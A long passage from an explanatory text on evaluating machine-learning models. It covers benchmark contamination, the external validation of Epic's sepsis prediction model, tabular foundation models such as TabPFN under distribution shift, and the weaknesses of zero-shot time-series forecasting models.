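A foundation model is a model pretrained on broad data so that people can apply it to many tasks, often zero-shot, meaning without any training on the new dataset. Pretraining adds a source of leakage that the evaluator does not control. Even if the evaluator splits a dataset carefully, the developer may have already pretrained the model on both the training and test portions.

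Public benchmarks are the test data most likely to have appeared in a model's pretraining data. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Monash archive, which put time series into one format for comparing forecasting methods, later became a common source of pretraining data. A company's unpublished records are much less likely to have been included. For the lender, contamination matters mainly when it uses published scores to decide which models to try.

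One remedy is to test on data that appeared after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Benchmarks such as LiveBench and LiveCodeBench do this for language models by adding new questions or selecting them by release date. But a new question may closely resemble an old one, and the developer may have trained the model further after the stated cutoff. A lower score on newer data is also ambiguous. If a model gets 80% on questions from 2024 and 70% on questions from 2026, it may have memorized some of the older ones, or the newer ones may be harder. Testing an older model whose training ended before both sets appeared helps distinguish these explanations. If its score also drops by 10 points, harder questions are the more likely explanation.

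A live benchmark rules out memorized answers by requiring models to submit forecasts before the outcomes occur. LiveHouse-TS does this with new observations, including temperatures, river flows, bicycle availability and market prices, from 15 public sources. It doesn't score a model on tasks issued before that model joined. Its rankings differ from those on fixed benchmarks.

However, models that join at different times are tested on different periods, some of which may be easier to forecast. Slow series also take a long time to test. For example, the benchmark includes annual GDP figures, which provide one new value per country each year. A live benchmark does not remove the need for test data from the intended use, because a model that forecasts river levels well may still do badly on a hospital's admissions.

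A third approach is to audit what data the model has had access to. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that calling a forecast "zero-shot" only means that nobody updated the model's parameters on the target series. The term doesn't reveal what the pretraining data contained, or whether the system looks up similar series when forecasting. They propose that developers disclose both, and that leaderboards separate systems that use only the target's history from those that retrieve outside data.

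This would make scores easier to interpret, but it is a proposal and depends on developers being willing to publish their sources. Even a complete list might not reveal a test series that appears in another collection under a different name. Finding such a copy would require searching the data.

### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

External validation tests a finished model on data collected independently of the training data, usually at another site. In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain that many studies instead use held-out patients from the same population, or similar patients from a later period. They argue that such tests provide little evidence about other hospitals, and that readers should treat the scores as upper bounds.

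A widely discussed example is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, a medical-records software company. Epic developed the first version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then tested it on records of 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019, with a risk score every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these hospitalizations (7%), using a definition that combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes and clinical signs.

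Epic's sepsis prediction model had an ROC AUC of 0.63 at Michigan Medicine. Epic's documentation and its research with other health systems had given figures of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At Michigan's alert threshold, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It still produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalizations, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, though some reports mistakenly describe the figure as 7% of the cases doctors missed.

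Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It objected that the study had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model, and had used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss even more cases, and it would not affect the ROC AUC, which covers every threshold. Epic's stronger point was that the model might have helped those 183 patients, which is possible even if it ranks patients poorly overall. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Siwicki reports on a separate study from MetroHealth in Cleveland, in which Epic's warning system led to faster antibiotic treatment.

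In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh explained the gap between the two sets of figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are used differently from one hospital to another, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had already intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals and patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

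The drop to 0.63 can't be attributed to the change of hospital alone, because the years, the definition of sepsis and which predictions were counted also differed. Later studies, some on a new version of the model, give an idea of how much each factor can matter.

Epic began work on that version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, as *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review reported. Hospitals can also train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the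 new one on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts.

| Test | Version | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's figures | 1 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan Medicine, 2018–2019 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 1 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic's figures | 2 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 2 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Mass General Brigham, 2024, three definitions of sepsis | 2 | 0.85–0.94 |

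The original model's AUC varied by 19 points between the four health systems, although the researchers defined sepsis the same way at each. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier external tests found a wider range, from 0.47 to 0.83. Differences in the mix of patients probably explain part of this variation. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other illnesses were more common.

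At Mass General Brigham, changing only the definition of sepsis moved the new model's AUC by 9 points on the same encounters. With the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. The choice of definition or prediction timing can therefore shift the AUC by an amount comparable to the 13-point gap between 0.63 and the bottom of Epic's original range.

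The new version of Epic's sepsis model performed better than the old one at all four health systems in the 2026 comparison. At two of them, its AUC was above the range Epic reported, so a developer's figure isn't always an upper bound, although all four systems had first trained the model on local data. They still needed local testing to set the alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed to send alerts at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare, in Georgia, at 37. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site.

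The test set in that comparison also left out some patients the hospitals would want to identify. Epic advises against using the score in a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who already met the sepsis criteria by then. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases, so the AUC of 0.82 applies to the other 70%. A hospital that wants early warning in its emergency department needs to know how many patients there would get no usable score.

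Another difficulty was that doctors could see the new model's alerts. An alert might prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, making the prediction look correct. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large effect less likely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent test. They trained the model on patients from January to May 2023, then used it to score patients from March to August 2024 without showing the scores to anyone treating them. A hospital can run this kind of test, a temporal split on live data, before deciding whether to use the model.

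## Testing models on tables

Epic's sepsis model and the lender's repayment model both use tables, in which each row is a case and each column is a fact about it. Tables lack some of the regularities that help models learn from photographs and text. The best kind of model for a table depends on how many rows it has and on whether new cases come from entities in the training data.

### What makes tables hard

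The lender's columns have no natural order and hold different kinds of data, such as an age in years, an income in dollars, a job code and a postcode, whereas the pixels of a photograph all measure light. A column's relation to the outcome can also be irregular. For example, defaults might jump just above the income at which applicants lose a housing benefit. Many columns are useless for the prediction because the lender collected them for another purpose.

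If one branch uses the code 3 for "self-employed" and another uses it for "retired", a model trained on the first branch's files will misread the second's without any error message. Numeric codes for categories are common, according to Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They documented every column of their benchmark, in which the table on lead in children's blood combines nearly 100 files and the sepsis table draws on more than 40,000. An evaluator can catch some mismatches by comparing how often each code appears in each source.

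### Why decision trees suit tables

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single column, such as whether income is below $20,000. Gradient boosting adds many small trees together, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the commonly used programs for gradient boosting.

The standard explanation of why trees do well comes from Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux's *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022). They compared tree-based models with neural networks on 45 datasets, trying about 400 random combinations of settings for each model on each dataset. The tree-based models performed better at every tuning budget. They then altered the datasets to find out why.

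One experiment smoothed the training labels to remove sharp jumps. The accuracy of the trees, which can represent a jump with one split, dropped markedly, while the networks' accuracy barely changed. This suggests that the networks had not been learning the jumps before the smoothing.

In another experiment, boosted trees lost little accuracy when the researchers removed the less important half of the columns. Adding columns of random numbers hurt simple neural networks more than it hurt trees, since a tree can avoid splitting on a column that doesn't help.

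The most striking result came from rotating the data. After putting age and income on a common scale, one could replace them with two mixtures:

0.8 × age + 0.6 × income  
−0.6 × age + 0.8 × income

The new columns contain the same information, but a rule that used only income now needs both columns. A simple neural network learns equally well from either version, so it doesn't benefit from the original columns having individual meanings, whereas trees do. When Grinsztajn and colleagues rotated all the columns, the networks went from performing worse than the trees to performing better.

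The main comparison used at most 10,000 training rows, with missing values removed and classes balanced. It also predates most of the foundation models that now compete with tree-based models.

### How tabular foundation models predict

A tabular foundation model needs no training on the lender's files. In a process called in-context learning, the lender supplies its past loans and their outcomes alongside a new application, and the model returns a prediction without changing its parameters. The best-known family of these models is TabPFN. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) explains that TabPFN was trained on synthetic tables generated by structural causal models, which are artificial systems of causes and effects. Each table is a small prediction problem, and training on a great many of them produces a general method for predicting from examples.

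Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, give the formula for the last step in TabPFN-3, the version of May 2026. The model turns each past loan i into a list of numbers kᵢ, called a key, and the new application into a list u, called a query. The weight on loan i is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · u) / [exp(k₁ · u) + … + exp(kₙ · u)]

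where kᵢ · u is large when the key and query match well. The predicted probability of repayment is the total weight on past loans that borrowers repaid. Suppose there are three past loans with match scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the borrowers repaid the first and third but not the second, the predicted probability is 0.76.

TabPFN's prediction depends on which examples are in the context and how the model weights them. A nearest-neighbour method works similarly, but TabPFN has learned which examples to treat as near.

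### BeyondArena's comparison

The broadest comparison so far is BeyondArena, from June 2026, whose treatment of random, temporal and grouped splits came up earlier. Its team examined 1,128 datasets and kept 142, discarding the rest mostly because they were duplicates, did not represent a real application or were not originally prediction tasks. It tested 11 models:

- linear or logistic regression
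- five tree-based models: random forests, extremely randomized trees, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost
- two neural networks, RealMLP and TabM
- three foundation models, TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT

The traditional models were tried with up to 25 random combinations of settings, and the best resulting versions could be combined into an ensemble. The foundation models ran as supplied, without fine-tuning.

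Foundation models did best on small datasets and on those with random splits. They significantly outperformed all the other models on half of the 142 datasets, and at least one of them matched the best traditional model on another 20%. Traditional models were clearly better on the remaining 42 datasets, many of which had more than 100,000 training rows, grouped or temporal splits, hundreds of columns, or categorical columns with more than 50 values.

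These properties tend to occur together. For instance, 57% of the temporal datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. *Beyond IID* therefore fitted a linear model that predicted the rank of the best foundation model on each dataset from all the properties at once. The only significant predictors were having more than 100,000 training rows and having a grouped split. Temporal data looked difficult for foundation models mainly because the temporal datasets were large.

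The main results exaggerated the effect of size because the team did not run TabPFN-2.6 or TabDPT on datasets above 100,000 rows and instead gave them the score of an untuned random forest. However, TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, which the team added for a separate analysis, did run on the 22 large datasets and still fell far behind. The grouped result also has a weakness, because the team removed or replaced the column that identified each group before testing, and TabPFN-2.6 did substantially better when it received the raw data.

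Several BeyondArena researchers helped create models in the comparison, including TabPFN-2.6, TabPFN-3, TabICLv2 and RealMLP. Four are affiliated with Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN. These ties could have biased the comparison towards the foundation models, for example through the choice of datasets. The finding that these models lose on large and grouped data is therefore more credible than if a competitor had reported it.

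*TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' own technical report, reaches a different conclusion about dataset size. On 13 datasets with up to a million training rows and 200 columns, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. The two studies used different datasets, and neither used many. A lender with a million past loans should probably start with boosted trees, then test TabPFN-3 on its own data rather than rely on either study.

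Foundation models need much less computation to set up than tuned traditional models, but more for each prediction. This extra computation matters little for a few hundred loan applications a day, but a lot for millions of card payments.

### TableShift and the size of the loss

BeyondArena mainly ranks models against one another, while TableShift measures how much accuracy they lose when the source of the data changes. TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, and each holds out one kind of school, region, patient or other group for testing. The table shows the change in accuracy for the best tuned XGBoost or LightGBM model on seven of these tasks.

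| Prediction | What changes | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Student's next answer is correct | School | −34.5 |
| Borrower repays a home equity credit line (HELOC) | Estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | Disability status | −14.5 |
| Patient develops sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | −6.1 |
| Child has high blood lead | Household poverty | −5.1 |
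| Person voted for president | Region | −2.6 |
| Worker earns $56,000 or more | Region | −1.3 |

Gardner and colleagues accepted only tasks on which strong models showed a significant performance gap, so the benchmark can't measure how often a change of source hurts performance.

Of the 19 methods tested, none consistently beat boosted trees. Some methods designed to withstand distribution shift narrowed the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar data, but mostly by lowering accuracy on the familiar data. An evaluator should therefore compare models by their accuracy on the new source, not by the size of this gap.

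Across all tasks and models, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data had a correlation of 0.81, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. Part of the correlation may arise because some tasks are easier than others on both kinds of data, so it is weaker evidence about how to choose among models for one task.

Accuracy fell most on the four tasks where the share of positive cases changed most. Some of this drop follows directly from the changed share. For example, a model that always predicts repayment falls from 90% to 60% accuracy when the share of borrowers who repay falls from 90% to 60%. Together, accuracy on familiar data and the change in the share of positive cases explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar data.

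### Nine foundation models on three of the tasks

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine foundation models on three TableShift tasks: HELOC, voting and childhood lead. These were four versions of TabPFN (2, 2.5, 2.6 and 3), two of TabICL, and Mitra, LimiX and TabFM. TabFM and LimiX have no voting results because that dataset, with 37,548 training rows and 380 columns, would have required too much computation.

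The foundation models' reported losses in ROC AUC ranged from 0.003 to 0.060. These can't be compared with the 22.6 points of accuracy that boosted trees lost on HELOC, because label shift alone can lower accuracy substantially without changing ROC AUC. The small losses therefore don't show that foundation models withstand shift better than trees. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on unfamiliar data, as in the original TableShift study.

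The HELOC figures are also imprecise, because the in-distribution test set has only 278 records. The models scored an AUC of about 0.72, and at that level sampling error alone has a standard deviation of at least about 0.03. The researchers ran each model with five random seeds, but this does not reduce the sampling error.

The paper contradicts itself on three points. Its introduction and analysis treat the TabPFN versions and TabFM as pretrained on real tables, but its description of TabFM refers to hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, and Kim and colleagues describe TabPFN as pretrained on synthetic data. The comparison between real and synthetic pretraining is therefore unreliable. The paper also calls label shift, represented by HELOC, the most relevant kind of shift, but the largest losses were on childhood lead, which it classes as a socioeconomic shift. Finally, it claims that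 every model got worse on every task, but some of the gaps it reports are negative, which means that some models did not get worse.

### Evidence that concept shift is common

Concept shift is likely in tables because the facts they leave out can differ between regions. A photograph of a cat usually contains everything needed to label it, but a loan file omits many relevant facts, such as the mortgage type in the earlier example.

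Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested this in 2023 with US census and traffic data. They needed to separate losses caused by different people from losses caused by different outcomes for similar people. To do so, they used a method that compares two places on a shared population, in which each kind of case x has a weight proportional to

p(x) × q(x) / [p(x) + q(x)]

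where p(x) and q(x) are its frequencies in the two places. Cases common in both places count most, and cases found in only one count for nothing. If a model does worse in the second place even on this shared population, the inputs are not to blame, so the method attributes that part of the loss to concept shift.

The researchers looked at 169 pairs of places or periods between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Concept shift was the main cause in 80% of these pairs according to the paper's introduction, but in 87% according to a later section. The table shows examples from the study. Its last column gives the R² between accuracy before and after the shift, across many versions of 22 methods.

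| Data and change | Loss (points) | Share from concept shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Road accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (simulated) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

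Accuracy in the first setting predicted accuracy in the second well when the inputs had changed, but often poorly under concept shift. A lender choosing a model for a new region therefore can't assume that the most accurate one in its current region will also be the most accurate there.

*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, last revised in August 2025) expands the study to 8 datasets and 172 pairs. Concept shift was again the most common kind, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. Details such as the underlying model and how the researchers chose its settings mattered more.

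Gardner and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear relation between concept shift and the accuracy lost on TableShift. The studies may disagree less than they appear to, because the same change can appear as concept shift in one and as label shift in the other. For example, if people with identical files become less likely to repay, the overall repayment rate usually falls too. The studies also used different data. There is good evidence that concept shift causes many of the large accuracy losses when models are used in a new place, but this evidence does not establish how common concept shift is in tables generally.

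Liu and colleagues recommend finding out where the relation has changed, then collecting outcomes or missing facts for those cases. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, they trained one income model on each place and used a small decision tree to describe the people for whom the two disagreed, mainly college graduates in jobs such as management, business and education. A lender could do the same with a few thousand repaid and defaulted loans from its new region.

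### Rare groups in the context

A tabular foundation model can also do badly when the relation stays the same but some groups are rare among its examples. Kim and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with simulated data containing four groups. Two groups each made up 45% of the examples given to TabPFN-3, and the other two each made up 5%. On a test set with equal numbers from every group, accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% on the worst one.

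The weights in the prediction formula help explain the failure. For a typical test case from a large group, examples from its own group received 97% of the weight. For a typical test case from a small group, examples from its own group received only 23%, so the prediction depended mostly on examples from other groups.

Kim and colleagues tried to fix this by training a small network that rescales the query u before the model compares it with the keys. This changes 8,320 parameters, or 0.016% of the model. They did not use true group labels. In one version, called GR, they clustered the training cases within each class and used the clusters as estimated groups. Instead of minimizing average loss, training then minimizes the largest of the clusters' losses:

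minimize max(L₁, L₂, …, L_G)

where L₁ is the average loss on the first of G clusters, and so on. A second version, called MS, gives the model several different subsets of the training data as context and trains against difficult mixtures of the resulting predictions.

In the simulation, GR raised the typical weight on a small group's own examples from 23% to 56%. The next table shows mean group accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, on real data. ACS Income is a set of census-based income tasks covering Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan.

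| Test | TabPFN-3 before | After GR | After MS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five standard datasets | 73.8% / 47.9% | 79.3% / 72.6% | 79.1% / 69.3% |
| ACS Income, within each state | 79.6% / 66.8% | 79.2% / 71.1% | 80.0% / 71.2% |
| ACS Income, from one state to another | 78.2% / 64.2% | 78.5% / 68.3% | 79.2% / 71.9% |
| ACS Income, Massachusetts only | 83.0% / 77.0% | 80.0% / 70.9% | 81.2% / 72.8% |

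On the five standard datasets, XGBoost had a worst-group accuracy of 46.0%, so the weakness is not limited to foundation models. Ordinary fine-tuning barely improved TabPFN-3's worst-group accuracy, which was 48.0% afterward. Fine-tuning the same parameters to reduce the largest cluster loss gave 69.0%, so most of the gain came from the training objective, not the choice of parameters.

In Massachusetts, both versions lowered both scores. Before adaptation, TabPFN-3's worst-group accuracy was 77.0% there, compared with 59.9% in Arizona and 63.5% in Michigan, where adaptation helped. Adaptation may do more harm than good when accuracy is already reasonably high across groups, so developers should test it on their own data.

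Kim and colleagues defined each group by an attribute and the true label, so one group might be women with high incomes and another women with low incomes. If high incomes are rare, a model that seldom predicts them will score badly on the high-income group. Some of the improvement could therefore come from predicting the rarer label more often, which could also be achieved by changing the decision threshold. Mean group accuracy gives every group equal weight, so it can rise while accuracy on the natural mix of cases falls. A lender considering this method would need to check both accuracy measures and how many good applicants the method newly rejects.

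### Large language models given tables as text

A large language model can also make predictions from a table if someone writes the rows out as text, which researchers call serialization. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) contrasts this with models such as TabPFN, which take the table itself as input. Serialization lets a language model use background knowledge that is unavailable to a decision tree, which can use only the values in the training table. For example, a language model trained on text about bankruptcies and mortgages may make a sensible prediction from a column's name with few or no labelled examples.

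Numbers are awkward for language models because these models process text in pieces called tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) divides a long number into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so it receives an income of 52000 as "520" and "00", and one of 5200 as "520" and "0". Both begin with the same token, although one is ten times the other. With a comma, 52,000 becomes "52", a comma and "000". Meta's Llama 2 (2023) receives each digit as a separate token. A model can learn to interpret these tokens, but it has to work out the size of a number, which a decision tree receives directly.

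Serialization also adds choices that have nothing to do with the applicant. The lender could write each row as a sentence or as comma-separated values, and put the columns and example rows in any order. A language model processes the examples as a sequence, so their order can affect its answer, whereas TabPFN-3's final step sums over the examples, which gives the same result in any order. An evaluator can measure these effects by writing the same 1,000 applications in several formats, shuffling the example rows, and counting how many predictions change. If 60 change after a shuffle, at least 6% of the decisions depend on the arbitrary order of the examples.

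Length is another constraint. If a row takes 150 tokens, 10,000 past loans take 1.5 million tokens, and the model must process all of them before making a prediction. In practice, a language model is often given only a small sample of the labelled data, while a boosted tree can train on all of it.

This fits the pattern that *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes in its review of tabular prediction. Language models have their clearest advantage when labels are extremely scarce, but as labels accumulate, boosted trees overtake them with much less compute. The review adds that language models also compete with TabPFN, which doesn't use language and already beats boosted trees on small datasets. These conclusions are from August 2026, and a newer language model could change the point at which trees overtake it, so any comparison should name the model and its release date and give every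 method the same labelled rows.

A well-known public table is a poor choice for such a comparison because the language model's pretraining data may have included it. Replacing the column names with neutral labels is a useful but inconclusive check for memorization. If accuracy falls, the model may have memorized the table, or it may have been making legitimate use of the names' meanings.

Language models can also prepare data for another model. BeyondArena used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a 2025 model from Alibaba, to turn each text entry into 32 numbers that any of its 11 models could use. It compared this with TF-IDF, an older method that counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. The language model's numbers worked better on 78% of the datasets with short texts, but on only 6% of those where entries averaged more than 50 characters. This may be because 32 numbers are too few to summarize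 a longer text.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) applies the idea to whole rows, to help a model adapt to concept shift between places. It covers 7,650 pairs of places in three census-based datasets, and warns that data from the old place may contain little information about the new one. A language model might supply information about Puerto Rico's economy that California's records leave out, but confirming that its predictions are accurate for Puerto Rico requires labelled cases from there.

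## Testing models on time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements of the same thing over time, such as the number of loan applications the lender receives each day. Much of what a model can learn from a time series is in the order of its values, whereas the rows of a loan table can be shuffled without losing information. The usual task is forecasting, which means predicting later values from earlier ones. The number of steps to predict is called the horizon.

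Time series can follow the same pattern at very different scales. A small branch might get 20 applications a day and the website 20,000, with both falling by half at weekends. A pattern that repeats at a fixed interval, like this one, is called a season, and a long-run rise or fall is called a trend. Which patterns are visible depends on the sampling rate, meaning how often values are recorded, and on how long the series runs. Daily totals don't show a lunchtime rush, and a month of hourly counts shows the weekly season but not the yearly one.

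A second series, called a covariate, may improve the forecast. If people tend to apply three days after opening an account on the lender's website, the number of new accounts is a leading covariate, because today's value helps predict applications three days from now.

### Baselines and scaled error

An average error of 200 applications could be good or bad, depending on how hard the series is to forecast. Comparing the model with two simple baselines helps show which it is. The naive forecast repeats the last observed value. The seasonal-naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier, so with a weekly season, the forecast for next Saturday is last Saturday's count. Both take almost no computation, so a model that can't beat them is hard to justify.

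The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) builds this comparison into the score:

MASE = (average of |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the test period) / (average of |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the training data)

Here yₜ is the actual value at time t, ŷₜ is the forecast, and m is the number of time steps in a season. The denominator is the average error the seasonal-naive forecast makes on the training data. MASE has no units, so evaluators can average it over series of different scales.

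Suppose that the lender has two years of quarterly data, in hundreds of applications, and a model forecasts the third year.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Year 2 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 24 |
| Year 3, forecast | 13 | 27 | 40 | 26 |
| Year 3, actual | 14 | 25 | 37 | 28 |

From year 1 to year 2, the quarters changed by 2, 2, 4 and 4, an average of 3. The model's errors are 1, 2, 3 and 2, an average of 2, so its MASE is 2/3, or 0.67. The seasonal-naive forecast has an average error of 3 and a MASE of 1. The naive forecast, which is 24 for every quarter, has an average error of 7 and a MASE of 2.33.

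MASE depends heavily on the choice of m. With m = 1, the denominator is the average change from one quarter to the next, which is 10. The model's MASE is then 0.2, and the naive forecast gets 0.7 even though it misses the season completely. A MASE below 1 therefore doesn't prove that a forecast is good. Comparing the model's score with the baselines' scores on the same test period is safer.

### How a foundation model forecasts a series

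Time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM, can forecast a new series without further training (zero-shot), using a stretch of its history called the context. Forecasting usually takes three steps, each of which can lose information or make it harder to use.

The first step is to normalize the context, for example by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that one model can handle both the small branch and the website. But unless the model also receives the original level, its forecasts can't account for whether a count is already close to zero and can't fall much further.

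Normalizing can also make exponential growth harder to recognize. The series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 doubles at every step. Its mean is about 32 and its standard deviation is about 41, so it normalizes to −0.75, −0.72, −0.67, −0.58, −0.38, 0.00, 0.78, 2.32. The first few values are now almost the same, and the ratio between neighbouring values is no longer constant. The correct next value, 256, becomes 5.41, which is far above anything in the context.

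The second step divides the series into pieces the model can process. Many models use patches, which are short runs of consecutive values, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. TimesFM 2.0 uses 1,280 numbers per patch (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025, *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*). That is more than enough to hold the values in a short patch, but the model still has to learn to recover details such as when a peak occurred. The first version of Chronos, from 2024, instead rounded each value to one of a fixed set of levels, which lost small differences and kept forecasts from going above the highest level.

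A forecast can't draw on data from before the start of the model's context. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested different context lengths for forecasting Poland's electricity load 24 hours ahead. Chronos-2 had an average percentage error of 6.7% with 120 hours of context and 4.4% with 624 hours. The shorter context covers only five days, so it doesn't include a full weekly cycle. More history does not always help, though. On second-by-second traffic counts, TimesFM's error fell from 36% to 21% as the context grew from 180 to 1,260 seconds, then rose slightly to 22.5% at 2,460 seconds.

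In the third step, the model produces the forecast. TimesFM predicts one patch, adds it to the context and predicts the next, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Training to minimize average error also favours smooth forecasts. If a spike of 80 extra applications is equally likely on any of four days, forecasting 20 extra on each day gives the lowest expected squared error, even though all 80 will arrive on a single day.

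### Simple series that the models get wrong

On real data, a smooth forecast may be the best possible. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by generating series whose ideal forecast is known. Its benchmark, SimpleTimeBench, works like a set of software unit tests and has 28 processes: four simple trends, six repeating patterns, three waves that change in height or frequency, nine kinds of pure noise and six irregular processes. One irregular process is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step.

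Each series had 256 values. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto, three foundation models that accept covariates, received the first 208 and forecast the last 48.

Chronos-2, Toto and Moirai all tended to miss toward the historical mean. On trends and repeating patterns, this happened 69% of the time for Chronos-2, 66% for Toto and 80% for Moirai, compared with about half the time if their errors were balanced. This measure counts the direction of the misses, not their size. On straight lines, 98% of Chronos-2's misses were toward the mean, but its error was only about 1% of the error from forecasting the historical mean.

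The models also responded too weakly to exponential growth. Ghoroghchian and colleagues measured how much the actual series moved from one step to the next relative to the forecast. This ratio was 1.90 for Chronos-2, 1.88 for Toto and 2.20 for Moirai, where 1 would be a match. Chronos-2's error on exponential series was still only 37% of the naive forecast's, but a simple regression could have had almost no error.

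The most surprising failure was in using covariates. In one set of tests, the models also received a copy of the target series shifted by 48 steps, so the last 48 values of the covariate were exactly the values to forecast. Copying them would have reduced the error to zero, but on random walks the covariate lowered Chronos-2's error only from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of the naive forecast.

Adding the covariate raised Moirai's error from 1.07 to 5.06 times the naive forecast's, and Toto's error rose by a similar amount. But the two models have nearly identical scores on several of the covariate tests, which is odd for models with different designs. The way the test supplied the covariate or read the results may be partly responsible for the increases.

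Chronos-2's interface distinguishes covariates known only up to the present from those known in advance, such as public holidays. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues supplied the future values as a covariate known in advance, with no shift, the model reproduced them almost perfectly. A user who knows that one series leads another by three days could therefore try shifting the leading series by three days and supplying it as a covariate known in advance.

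Fine-tuning helped with individual weaknesses. After training on exponential series, Chronos-2 improved by more than 50% on three measures, so normalization does not make exponential growth impossible to forecast. Training on leading covariates reduced its error on random walks from 1.02 to 0.77 times that of the naive forecast, which is still far from zero.

Fine-tuning on all 28 processes together brought only marginal gains. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect a limit in the model's architecture, but they used a single learning rate and acknowledge that longer training or other methods might help. The experiments show that the released model has these weaknesses, but they provide much less evidence about what its architecture could learn.

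### A river with a 14-hour warning

Ghoroghchian and colleagues tested whether the covariate problem also occurs in real data, using readings from two gauges about 100 miles apart on the Delaware River. Changes in flow at the upstream gauge reach the downstream one roughly 14 hours later, so the upstream readings help predict the next 14 hours downstream. The researchers compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, a linear model with only 840 parameters.

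| Model | MASE, downstream data only | MASE, with upstream covariate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 8.82 | 6.69 | 24% |
| Chronos-2 | 7.16 | 6.74 | 6% |

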